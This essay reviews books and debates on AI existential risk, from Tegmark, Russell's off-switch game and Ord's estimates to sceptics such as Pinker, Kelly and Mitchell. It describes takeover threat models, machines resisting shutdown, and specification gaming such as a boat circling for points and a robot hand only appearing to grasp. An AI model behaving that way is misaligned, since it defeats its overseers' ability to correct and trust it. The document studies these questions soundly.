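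Tegmark's scenario is still essentially Bostrom's fast takeoff with a single winner, which Robin Hanson criticized in his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom* ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). Tegmark writes that he has seen "fairly steady progress" in AI for a long time, and he also discusses slower takeoffs and worlds with several powers. According to Hanson, Tegmark takes a fast takeoff seriously because he suspects that simple designs for human-level machines exist, and because nobody could catch a team that grew fast enough. The second point is true, but it doesn't make such a team more likely. Tegmark recommends humility about ruling things out, which is a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff but not to expect one.

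He is better on why a machine needn't be evil to be dangerous. He argues that the risk is competence rather than malice. People who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam have nothing against ants. In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from the book, Tegmark (2017) also argues that a machine could want to survive and grab resources without having been shaped by evolution, which some critics had thought necessary. This is instrumental convergence again, and he illustrates it with a computer game simple enough to check. A robot's only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. It can't save any more sheep once it has run into a bomb, so it has a reason to avoid bombs. It will save more if it explores and finds a shortcut, a potion that makes it faster, and a gun.

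Tegmark divides alignment into three problems: getting an AI to learn people's goals, to adopt them, and to keep them as it improves. He is less confident than Bostrom that an AI would keep its goals. Bostrom thought nearly any agent would try to preserve them, but Tegmark points out that a better understanding of the world can make a goal meaningless. An AI built to get as many souls as possible into heaven might discover that there are no souls. Similarly, people use birth control even though natural selection shaped their desires in ways that led them to have children. If Tegmark is right, even an AI that starts with good goals may not stay safe.

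Learning the goals is hard too. A machine that watches a firefighter run into a burning building and save a baby might conclude that she values the baby's life, or that she ran in because she was cold. Inverse reinforcement learning, or working out goals from behaviour, needs many examples to tell such explanations apart. Tegmark mentions that Stuart Russell had launched a research centre at Berkeley to work on it.

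### Russell's uncertain machine

Russell wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) for general readers, but he also hoped to convince AI specialists "to rethink their fundamental assumptions" (quoted in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*). He had helped to teach those assumptions as co-author of the field's standard textbook. The main one is that engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Russell thinks this is a mistake because people can't list everything they care about, and a capable machine may sacrifice whatever they left out. As Russell (2017) put it in slides for an earlier talk, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a fixed objective also gives the machine a reason to disable its off-switch.

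Russell's present-day example was the recommender system, the software that chooses what people see next on social media. Its operators might tell it to maximise clicks. It can do that by showing people what they like, or by changing them until their clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggested that the second method could push people toward extreme views, because extremists are more predictable. The software doesn't have to understand politics for this to happen. The example let the alarmed side point to software that most readers had on their phones, but Russell inferred the effect from the incentive and didn't measure it. A system that optimises only for the next click gains nothing by changing the user, so the argument applies only to systems that optimise for behaviour over a longer period.

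Russell's remedy is a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out unsure what they are and has to learn them from what people do. In his example, a robot assistant called Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a busy woman called Harriet. Robbie thinks the value of the booking to her, *U*, is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. It has three options:

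- Book at once. The expected value is the middle of the range, 10.
- Switch itself off. Nothing happens, so the value is 0.
- Propose the booking and let Harriet decide. There is a 60% chance that *U* is positive, in which case she agrees and gets 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that it is negative, in which case she switches Robbie off and gets 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

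Deferring beats booking by 8, and all of that comes from the bad bookings that Harriet prevents (a 40% chance of losing 20 on average). The general rule is

$$E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(E[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of letting Harriet choose, since she knows *U*, and the right side is the best Robbie can do alone. The left side is strictly larger whenever Robbie thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues had proved this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

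The proof needs a good many assumptions:

- Robbie really aims at Harriet's preferences, and not at something that merely resembles them.
- Harriet knows what the hotel is worth to her, and agrees only if it is worth having.
- Robbie hears her answer correctly and is sure that she means it.
- Asking costs nothing and doesn't change what she wants.
- Robbie maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly.

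In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows how easily the result fails without them. Suppose Robbie is more confident about the hotel and puts its value between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Robbie still asks. Now suppose Harriet's answer is sometimes wrong, because the line is noisy or she is fooling herself. If that happens more than about 1.2% of the time, Robbie does better to book without asking. The other rows of this table give the same calculation for Russell's original numbers and for a Robbie that is sure Harriet will like the hotel.

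| Robbie's range for the value | Book at once | Ask, if her answers are reliable | Error rate above which booking wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |
| 10 to 110 | 60 | 60 | 0% |

So the reason to defer shrinks as the machine grows more confident. That does little harm if Robbie has learned Harriet's tastes correctly, but it will be just as confident if it has learned them wrongly, which is when she needs the switch. Neth doubts that engineers could build the machine to ignore the possibility of misleading answers, because such a machine would be bad at many useful jobs that involve people. A working off-switch also wouldn't solve the recommender problem, since a system can let people turn it off and still change what they want.

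Learning from behaviour can also go wrong when the person is sensible. Russell (2019) gives a toy example, again in slides, in which someone values a staple at 51 cents and a paperclip at 49. She first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot that doesn't know her values watches, and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Two staples are worth the most at first, at $1.02, but the robot would then make 90 more, bringing the total to $46.92. One of each is worth only $1.00, but the robot would then make 50 of each, bringing the total to $51.00. She should therefore give up two cents at first to teach the robot, but it will interpret her choice correctly only if it knows that she may be teaching.

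Another difficulty is deciding whose preferences count. Russell rejects a machine that is loyal only to its owner, since an owner may not care about anybody else. Hanson objects to this in *Russell's Human Compatible*. He also objects to Russell's brisk dismissal of whole brain emulation. He argues that emulations are basically human minds, so an argument for banning them would seem to rule out humans as well.

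The off-switch result is best read as a proof that a machine could have a reason to accept correction, which counters the claim that an intelligent machine must resist it. The proof doesn't show how to train a neural network to have such a reason, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising expected value.

### Christian's family of failures

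*The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the science writer Brian Christian, is mostly about failures that had already happened and the researchers trying to prevent them, so it isn't strictly an alarmed book. But Christian treats biased software, unreadable models and possible loss of control as related problems, because in each a system learns something other than what its makers intended.

The bias often comes from the data. Some programs learn what words mean by tracking which other words appear near them, and can then do a kind of arithmetic with the results. When researchers took "computer programmer", subtracted "man" and added "woman", one such program returned "homemaker", an association it had picked up from the text without being told to.

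Such mistakes are hard to find in an opaque model. In the 1990s the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but a simpler model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home could have discharged some of the patients in most danger. The neural network had probably learned the same rule, but nobody could read it to check, so Caruana advised against using it.

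Specification gaming, the member of the family closest to Bostrom's stories, occurs when a system scores well on the measure it was given but defeats the measure's purpose. Researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* and rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Garfinkel mentions a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be touching the object.

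The boat is a real example of perverse instantiation, outside philosophers' stories, but it is poor evidence for a catastrophe. Its makers noticed the problem by watching, and it did nothing to stop them from changing the reward. Unfair treatment also fits awkwardly in this family of problems. A company may be content with a system that treats some people unfairly, and then the conflict is between the company and those people, as the present-harms critics would say. Aligning the system better with the company's wishes wouldn't help the people treated unfairly.

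### Ord's 1 in 10

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares existential risks, from asteroids to engineered pandemics. He puts the total risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. AI that isn't aligned with human values accounts for the largest share, at 1 in 10. He puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each.

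Ord's reasons for worry largely follow Bostrom's and Russell's. He adds that an AI wouldn't need robots to take over, because it could copy itself across the internet and pay or persuade people to act for it. He reaches his figure through an informal argument rather than a model. He starts from what he takes to be the overall expert view, an even chance that machines will outperform people at almost every task within the century. He then argues that nobody should be shocked if such machines ended up in control of the future, especially given how hard alignment looks.

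If the chance that human-level machines arrive is 1 in 2, a total risk of 1 in 10 implies a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe once they exist. There is much less evidence for this second number. Ord cites a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, whose median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. They also assumed that human-level machines would arrive, so Ord's implied figure is four times theirs. He had thought about the question for longer than most of them, but he had also spent years among people who were worried about it.

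Ord warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and he had already allowed for serious efforts to reduce the danger. His figure for AI is useful mainly for comparison, since even a third of it would be about thirty times his figure for nuclear war.

### What is left without a sudden jump

Meanwhile, people who took AI risk seriously had begun to disagree about why. At a conference in January 2019, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo was struck by how much people's reasons varied. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six arguments, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest.

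In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, published a few months later, Adamczewski (2019) asked how gradual progress in AI would affect Bostrom's case. It would make a takeover by one machine and a successful treacherous turn less likely. Engineers also wouldn't have to get alignment right on the first attempt, because they could learn from the failures of weaker systems.

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had both dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability but still saw misalignment as the source of danger. In Christiano's account, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems, which pursue whatever is easy to measure. For example, a system meant to help the police reduce crime might only reduce the number of crimes reported. People gradually lose their influence over what happens, without any single machine seizing power. His argument assumes that AI systems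 become much more capable than humans, but not that any one system is far ahead of the others.

People might not correct the problem while the systems are still weak, because a slightly misaligned system can be useful enough to keep and still be difficult to fix. Hanson saw Christiano's story as a version of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which someone hires a doctor or a builder whose interests differ from their own. He objected that nothing in the research on that problem suggests that a cleverer agent is a worse one to hire. Christiano replied, and the exchange petered out. Garfinkel thought such a potentially important argument deserved more than a few short blog posts.

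The other substitutes don't involve alignment. Criminals or dictators could misuse AI, it could make war between great powers more likely, or competition could force people to give up things they value to keep up. These dangers are easier to believe in than a paperclip maximiser. But Adamczewski thought they would rarely be existential in scale, and they aren't obviously peculiar to AI, since other powerful technologies carry similar risks. Russell's complaint about fixed objectives holds up better than most of Bostrom's case, because an objective can be wrong however slowly the machine improves. Yudkowsky and Soares later tried to defend the stronger conclusion, extinction, without relying on a fast takeoff.

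### Garfinkel's criticism

Garfinkel entered the field because *Superintelligence* convinced him, but in a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, he argued for "measured skepticism". *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a sympathetic reply, complained that the field had no good critics, because machine learning researchers who found the arguments obviously wrong didn't think them worth a proper answer. Garfinkel gave the arguments a proper answer in his long interview with Lempel and colleagues.

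Garfinkel thought many of the classic arguments assumed that AI would do nothing very important for years, and then, within perhaps a month, somebody would have a program with roughly the abilities of a human mind. He called this the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he took from Yudkowsky. He expected AI systems to take on more tasks each year instead. By the time one of them could do everything a person can, the world would already be full of systems that did most things better than people, and people would have had years of smaller failures to learn from. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separates the question of whether human-level AI would arrive suddenly from whether progress would explode afterwards, because people often confuse the two.

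Garfinkel also rejected the idea of a race between people making machines cleverer and people trying to find a way to give them good goals. He argued that in practice engineers have to do both at once. If they reward a house-cleaning robot only for removing dust, it will rip open the cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want that robot, so its makers would have to teach it what people care about before they could sell it. But he admitted that an AI that plans cities might behave sensibly enough for people to use it while its goals were still wrong in ways too subtle for them to notice.

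His remaining objection was to instrumental convergence as a forecast. He argued that even if most possible goals would lead a very capable machine to do terrible things, the forecast should depend on which designs engineers are likely to end up with. Most possible aircraft have at least one window open, since there is only one way for all of them to be closed, but manufacturers don't build aircraft with open windows.

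This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from the number of possible minds. But an open window is easy to see, and engineers in 2020 had no comparable way to spot a bad goal in a neural network. Researchers at MIRI had recently made a related point about what they called mesa-optimisation. Training selects systems that behave well, but a system might behave well in training while having some other goal. Natural selection, for instance, favoured reproduction and produced people who want many other things. Garfinkel felt he didn't fully understand the idea, which rested mainly on one recent paper. He still expected people to see warning signs, because children lie long before they are good at it, and with millions of AI systems in use, somebody should notice the ones that lie badly.

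Garfinkel's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from an AI accident had fallen roughly tenfold. He still thought the danger might be real, and compared himself to someone who finds a doubtful assumption and a missing step in a mathematical proof but knows the theorem may be true anyway. He continued to support work on AI safety, but he was uneasy about urging people to change careers based on one book and some blog posts.

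### Old arguments or new ones

The philosopher William MacAskill had remarked that many of the most prominent people in the field no longer pushed Bostrom's arguments. Since their reasons had changed but their conclusion hadn't, this invites the same suspicion that Collier later had about Yudkowsky. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replies that the new arguments refine the old ones. On this view, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had shown that if machines ever match people at everything, including AI research, they will then improve very quickly. Christiano agreed but, unlike them, expected AI to transform the economy before it reached human level.

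The reply compares AI with earlier inventions. Guns improved gradually over centuries. Powered flight arrived suddenly, partly because so few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because a chain reaction doesn't happen until every part is in place. AI attracts too much effort to resemble early flight, so anyone who predicts a jump has to show that intelligence is like a chain reaction. Gradual progress can still be fast. If fairly weak systems can already speed up research a little, human-level AI should arrive sooner than it would if all the acceleration came at the end.

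The reply is convincing about self-improvement, where the two sides shared a premise, but less convincing about the rest of Bostrom's case. Christiano describes humans gradually losing influence, which is a different disaster from a takeover by one machine and has different remedies.

The timing makes it doubtful that machine learning explains the whole change. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online discussion of the interview, Garfinkel acknowledged that machine learning had largely overtaken the older methods by the time *Superintelligence* came out. Many of the arguments for gradual progress could have appeared more than a decade earlier, and some did. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on the subject, pointed out that he had raised problems with the classic case. Another participant thought that few individuals had changed their minds in any major way, and that younger people with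 different views had joined them. Garfinkel was sure that average opinion had moved, but couldn't fully explain why.

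## 2015 to 2022: reassuring books before ChatGPT

Garfinkel doubted the classic arguments but still supported work on AI safety. The reassuring books of those years called the alarm itself a mistake, though they disagreed about what kind. They made at least six arguments, and Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, ran several of them together in a few pages of *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The arguments should be considered separately because some books denied that advanced AI would be dangerous, while others denied only that it was coming soon, which does not show that it would be safe.

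Two of the books below were not on the earlier list. Kevin Kelly's *The Inevitable* (2016) is a cheerful book about technology in general, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) is closer to an academic monograph than a trade book.

| Argument | Book | What the author denies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI projects human motives onto machines, and a clever machine would know what people meant | Pinker, *Enlightenment Now* | The danger | A machine that resists shutdown unprompted, or understands an instruction and defeats its purpose anyway |
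| Intelligence is not one scale that can explode | Kelly, *The Inevitable* | The danger, though Kelly allows a small chance | One machine that beats people at nearly every mental task |
| Deep learning lacks common sense | Mitchell, *Artificial Intelligence*; Marcus and Davis, *Rebooting AI* | Nearness | A system made mainly by deep learning that copes reliably with unfamiliar everyday situations |
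| Machines cannot do the guesswork that finds hypotheses | Larson, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | Nearness | A machine that finds good explanations nobody had thought of |
| Human-level AI is mathematically impossible | Landgrebe and Smith | The danger, for ever | Any machine with human-level general ability |
| The subject distracts from labour, resources and power | Crawford, *Atlas of AI* | Neither; she thinks it is the wrong question | Nothing a machine does, only evidence about where attention goes |

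### Borrowed motives and stupid genies

Pinker thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He had made this point in the title of a 2015 essay, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, but *Enlightenment Now* reached a much larger audience. Bill Gates, who had also endorsed *Superintelligence*, called *Enlightenment Now* "My new favorite book of all time", according to *A Detailed Critique of One Section*.

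In *We're told to fear robots*, an adapted extract in Popular Science, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else. He argues that in people, reasoning comes with a desire to dominate rivals because natural selection is a competition. A machine designed by engineers has no such history, so it could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily barbecue themselves for humans to eat. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* applies the same reasoning to the survival instinct.

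This is a good answer to films about robots but a poor one to Bostrom, since it is essentially his own orthogonality thesis. Pinker recognised this in a 2020 debate with Stuart Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute, where he called the thesis a "fancy-schmancy" name for a distinction that the philosopher David Hume had drawn. Bostrom's worry comes from the next step, instrumental convergence, to which Pinker offered two counterexamples. His iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings. The phone doesn't plan anything, so it is weak evidence about machines that do. The bee is a better example, but it partly supports Bostrom. A bee gives up its life for the colony, as we would expect of an agent that values survival only as a means to something else.

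Russell replied that instrumental convergence does not require a will to dominate, and that he knew of no serious writer on the subject who expected AI to have one. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, had cited Pinker. A reply to Shermer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists likewise rejected the idea that a superintelligence would need emotions to be a threat.

Pinker also argues that stories about paperclips are "self-refuting", because their designers are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The machine can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. He holds that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals, so a robot that shoots the light when told to "Kill the light" belongs only in a television comedy.

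MIRI had already given Davis the main reply, that a machine can understand a wish without being motivated to honour it. Pinker's own separation of goals from intelligence strengthens that reply. Pinker could answer that competent engineers will make the machine care about people's wishes, and perhaps they will, but then people are relying on the engineers' skill and not on the machine's intelligence. Engineers also have to give a system its aims before it is clever enough to help choose them.

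In the debate, Pinker objected that nobody designs even a car with only one goal, since cars have brakes as well as engines. Russell called this a red herring, because any number of goals still adds up to one ranking of possible futures, and the list of goals will still have gaps. For example, nobody listing human values would think to include the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine changed it.

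Pinker's argument about testing is stronger. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter in the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), he notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the early twentieth century. Engineers and governments did this by learning from accidents, and Pinker sees no reason why they would suddenly stop. Russell pointed out that Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault that made some of its answers wrong. The safety record is good evidence about technologies whose failures first show up as small accidents, but much weaker evidence about Bostrom's treacherous turn, where the test results themselves are misleading.

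Russell and Pinker were closer than their rhetoric suggested. Russell did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings and a strong reaction to them. Pinker allowed that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. They disagreed mainly about whether talking about outlandish failures is part of good engineering or a distraction from it. Pinker also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. This was wrong at the time, since Goertzel had such a project and both DeepMind and OpenAI had announced that aim.

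### Is there one scale of intelligence?

Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, thinks that all minds are specialised, including human minds. In *Why we need to create AI*, an extract from *The Inevitable*, Kelly (2017) suggests that AI could stand for "alien intelligence", since its value will lie in thinking differently from people.

Kelly turned this into an attack on Bostrom in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website, The Technium. Bostrom had drawn intelligence as a line running from small animals to geniuses and then beyond them. On Kelly's view, "smarter than humans" has no meaning, because nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus in order along such a line. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator is a genius at arithmetic. He adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so minds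 built for one job will outperform a mind that does everything.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, uses a baseball analogy. Running, throwing, accurate hitting and powerful hitting are different skills, and a center fielder needs them all. Every major-league center fielder is better than the essay's author at each of them, and so is far better overall. A reader objected that people know which skills a center fielder needs and can measure them, whereas nobody has such a list for intelligence. The lack of a list makes it hard to say when a machine has overtaken people, but it doesn't prevent a machine from doing so.

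Kelly's point about trade-offs has a similar gap, because it applies only to minds with the same resources. A machine with vastly more memory and speed than a brain could lose to a specialised program at every task and still beat every human at all of them. A machine also wouldn't need to be superior at everything to take over. Hacking, strategy and persuasion might be enough. Russell made this point with chimpanzees, which are better than people at remembering long strings of digits but are in no position to compete with people.

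Kelly's description of intelligence has held up better than the conclusion he drew from it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) still argue against placing intelligence on a single line, and expect AI to be superhuman at some things, subhuman at others and prone to mistakes that few people would make. That isn't obviously reassuring, because a system with superhuman skill and odd lapses of judgement could be harder to manage than one without the lapses.

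Kelly also makes a separate, stronger argument against an intelligence explosion. He found evidence that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, but none that its abilities were. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation, so exponential growth in effort produces steady progress. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rises as fast as optimisation power.

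Kelly also mocks "thinkism", the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking hard, because researchers have to run experiments and cells grow at their own pace. Pinker borrows a related example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a better chip for itself. Making the chip would still take a factory, materials from all over the world and a great deal of energy. This is a serious objection to a takeoff that lasts days, but it has less force against one that lasts years, or against gains from better software, which need no new factory.

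Kelly ends by conceding that he could be wrong and that the chance of a runaway AI is "greater than zero". He compares it to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but shouldn't govern policy on everything else. He also agrees with the people he criticises that engineers should try to make AI friendly.

### Tests of common sense

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist, and Gary Marcus, who wrote *Rebooting AI* with Davis, is a cognitive scientist. All three thought that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, picked up statistical patterns without learning how the world works. In the Mindscape podcast episode *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, Mitchell discussed machines' lack of "folk physics", the everyday knowledge that lets a child predict what will happen to a dropped cup. *Melanie Miller says as someone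 who has worked in A.I. for decades* (2018), a blog post that gets her surname wrong, quotes her as saying that she had seen predictions of imminent human-level AI fail before and was "certain" that the latest ones would too.

These authors could point to tests. The best known was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. In an example from Quartz's *Easy questions that computers are terrible at answering*, a program reads "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and has to say who was weak. If "heavy" replaces "weak", the answer changes from the man to the son. Because the two sentences are otherwise identical, Levesque and his colleagues expected that tricks based on word patterns would fail and that a machine would have to know something about lifting.

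Six programs entered the first contest, in New York in 2016, and did badly. Oren Etzioni joked that an AI that couldn't tell what "it" referred to was unlikely to take over the world, but scores later rose sharply.

| Year | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | First system to do better than chance | Original Winograd set | 57.1% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, a language model with extra training | Original Winograd set | 90.1% |
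| 2019 | The same model | WinoGrande, a larger and harder set | 79.1% (people: about 94%) |
| 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI's language model | A Winograd set | Nearly 90% |
| 2021 | Best systems | Winograd questions in the SuperGLUE tests | About 97%, roughly the same as people |

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports machines' scores on the original set of Winograd schemas. The scores rose in a year from barely above the roughly 50% expected from guessing to nearly human level, around the time Mitchell, Marcus and Davis published their books.

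Davis and Marcus acknowledged the result in the title of a paper they wrote with Kocijan and others, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022). The same group's *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) says that Levesque's prediction about tricks had proved false. But it also says the winning systems lacked common sense, because they still could not reliably answer simple questions about a story or an everyday situation.

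*Rebooting AI* takes an example of such a story from Laura Ingalls Wilder's *Farmer Boy*. A boy asks a man whether he has lost a pocketbook, and the man slaps his hand to his pocket. Any reader knows why, and knows that he hadn't noticed the loss before, though Wilder states neither. The reading tests of the day required less. In SQuAD, the most popular, the answer was always a phrase in the passage. A system from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.4% on it in January 2018, against 82.3% for people. Yet in 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford had added to each passage one irrelevant sentence that a person would hardly have noticed, and the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75 to 36 out of 100.

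The critics had good evidence that high scores could hide shallow methods, but the Winograd results were also a problem for them. If failing the test was a reason to doubt that AI was a threat, passing it should have been a small reason to worry. Few sceptics took it that way. In February 2020, months after machines had scored above 90% on the test, neither older nor newer methods could "make any headway" on common sense, according to the subheading of Mind Matters' *Superintelligent AI Is Still a Myth*. Critics can fairly reject a test that turns out to have a loophole, but if they do so every time, they should say in advance which test would convince them. The 2020 review calls only for something "more probing".

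Mitchell, Marcus and Davis could be right about deep learning without settling the argument with the alarmed side, because Russell agreed with them. He told Pinker that a child learns what a giraffe is from one crude drawing, whereas a neural network needs thousands or millions of examples. His response to people who said they would surpass human intelligence by making their systems a thousand times larger was "I just smile". He expected superintelligence by the end of the century, later than most of his colleagues did. In *Human Compatible*, he warned about what would happen if researchers made the missing breakthroughs.

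Mitchell didn't dismiss the question of control either. In her December 2022 *Quanta Magazine* column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she recalls an old computer command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which guessed what the user had been trying to type. She considers getting machines to grasp people's intentions an important problem that requires a better understanding of intelligence itself. Readers could easily take "far off" to mean "never". Kassan's *Skeptic* magazine review of her 2019 book is titled *Ten Years Away…and Always Will Be*.

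### Guesswork, and a claim of impossibility

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, tried to say exactly what was missing, using three kinds of inference described by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule, as when we know that rain wets the lawn and conclude that it is wet because it rained. Induction finds a rule in many cases, as when the lawn has been wet after every rainfall so far. Abduction guesses at an explanation, as when we see a wet lawn and think that perhaps it rained, or perhaps the neighbour's sprinkler was on. There are endless possible explanations, and people somehow think of the few worth considering.

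In Larson's history of AI, older programs used deduction and machine learning uses induction, but neither can produce abduction, which people need for science and ordinary conversation. The "myth" of his title is that human-level AI is inevitable. He argues that nobody has a theory of how to build it, though he doesn't say that a machine could never perform abduction. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) report in *AI Risk Skepticism* that he also complains that researchers neglect the hard problem in favour of practical applications. They reply that an unclear path is no reason to put off safety work, and that many people a generation earlier would have called existing AI impossible.

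Larson also argues that because nobody knows how to program abduction, engineers are not on the way to it. That inference made sense when programmers wrote AI by hand, but training can give a system abilities that its makers cannot explain. Nobody wrote the rules of English into GPT-3, for example, yet it produced grammatical English. In 2021 it was an open question whether training could also produce good guesses, and Larson could only wait to find out, because his theory did not answer it.

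Landgrebe, an entrepreneur in AI, and Smith, a philosopher, make the boldest claim of all. In outline, they argue that:

- a computer can only run mathematical models, so a machine with human intelligence would need an adequate model of it
- human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body in their surroundings
- the parts of such a system, and the ways they interact, keep changing, so nobody can write equations that predict it, and past behaviour is not a fair sample from which to learn future behaviour
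- therefore no computer will ever have human-level intelligence, or a will of its own with which to take over

The third step is largely right about prediction, since nobody can forecast what a particular person will say next year. The first step is the weak point. Engineers built aircraft without a working model of a bird, and AlphaGo wins at Go partly by playing out huge numbers of possible games, which no human player does. The Princeton reply to Kelly applies here too. A superintelligence doesn't have to be like a human mind; it "only needs to outperform us". A simulation of the weather, another complex system, cannot reproduce the actual weather of a day next year, but it can produce a plausible day. Likewise, a machine might hold a good conversation without being able to reproduce what any real person would say in it.

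The claim is easy to test because a single machine with general human ability would refute it, although repeated failures to build one could not prove it. It is also a strong claim to rest on one disputed premise.

### The wrong question

In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford, a researcher who has long studied the social effects of AI, argues that AI is an industry with mines, workers and owners. She visits a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse where software sets the pace of work, and describes the police mugshots that researchers use to test face recognition. She spends little of the book on whether machines could become superintelligent. She thinks people who hope superintelligence will save humanity and people who fear it will destroy humanity make the same mistake, because both treat the technology as an independent force and ignore the companies and governments behind it.

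Pinker also thinks existential risk is a distraction, but from different problems. He told Russell that it draws clever people away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. If a tiny chance of extinction justifies any expense, he said, people should also prepare for "toxic killer gerbils". Russell asked whether Pinker would want a discussion first if somebody were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding them. That reply answers Pinker's comparison but not Crawford's objection, which is to the spending itself.

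Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy insist that society doesn't have to choose between working on AI safety and working on other problems. They dismiss the conflict too quickly, since news coverage and parliamentary time are limited. But while Crawford's reporting shows that there are harms in warehouses and mines, she would need evidence that fear of extinction takes attention away from them, and does not simply make people more suspicious of AI companies in general.

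### Catalogues of scepticism

The most thorough list of such arguments from this period is in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey by a University of Louisville computer scientist who strongly opposes them. It sorts 35 named objections into six groups. Thirteen of the objections are technical, including "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "If AI is as Capable as You Say, it Will not Make Dumb Mistakes", a fair summary of Pinker. The list shows how varied the objections are, but not how many people held each one.

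Yampolskiy wanted to reduce scepticism, and he likens its more extreme forms to climate change denial. The 2023 survey classifies objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes the objections are mistaken. Yampolskiy also discounts most of the critics, arguing that psychologists and most AI researchers are not experts on AI safety, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. That leaves AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they were already worried. His warning about conflicts of interest in the industry is reasonable, although a safety researcher's funding may also depend on the danger being real.

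He calls refusing to see any risk in existing systems "pure denialism". These books dealt with future superintelligence, and he accepts "skepticism" as a fair word for doubts about that risk, because the evidence is weaker and nobody yet had such a system to test.

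## 2023 and 2024: the first books written after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, an author who warned about AI had to persuade readers that a machine might one day hold a conversation or write a working program. After that, readers could try it for themselves. This made the opening chapters of a book warning about AI easier to write, and a reassuring book harder, because "AI doesn't work" was no longer a complete answer. But it didn't settle whether AI was dangerous, since a program that can write a decent cover letter may still be harmless. To argue that AI could lead to catastrophe, alarmed authors increasingly relied on what AI researchers believed.

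### The extinction statement

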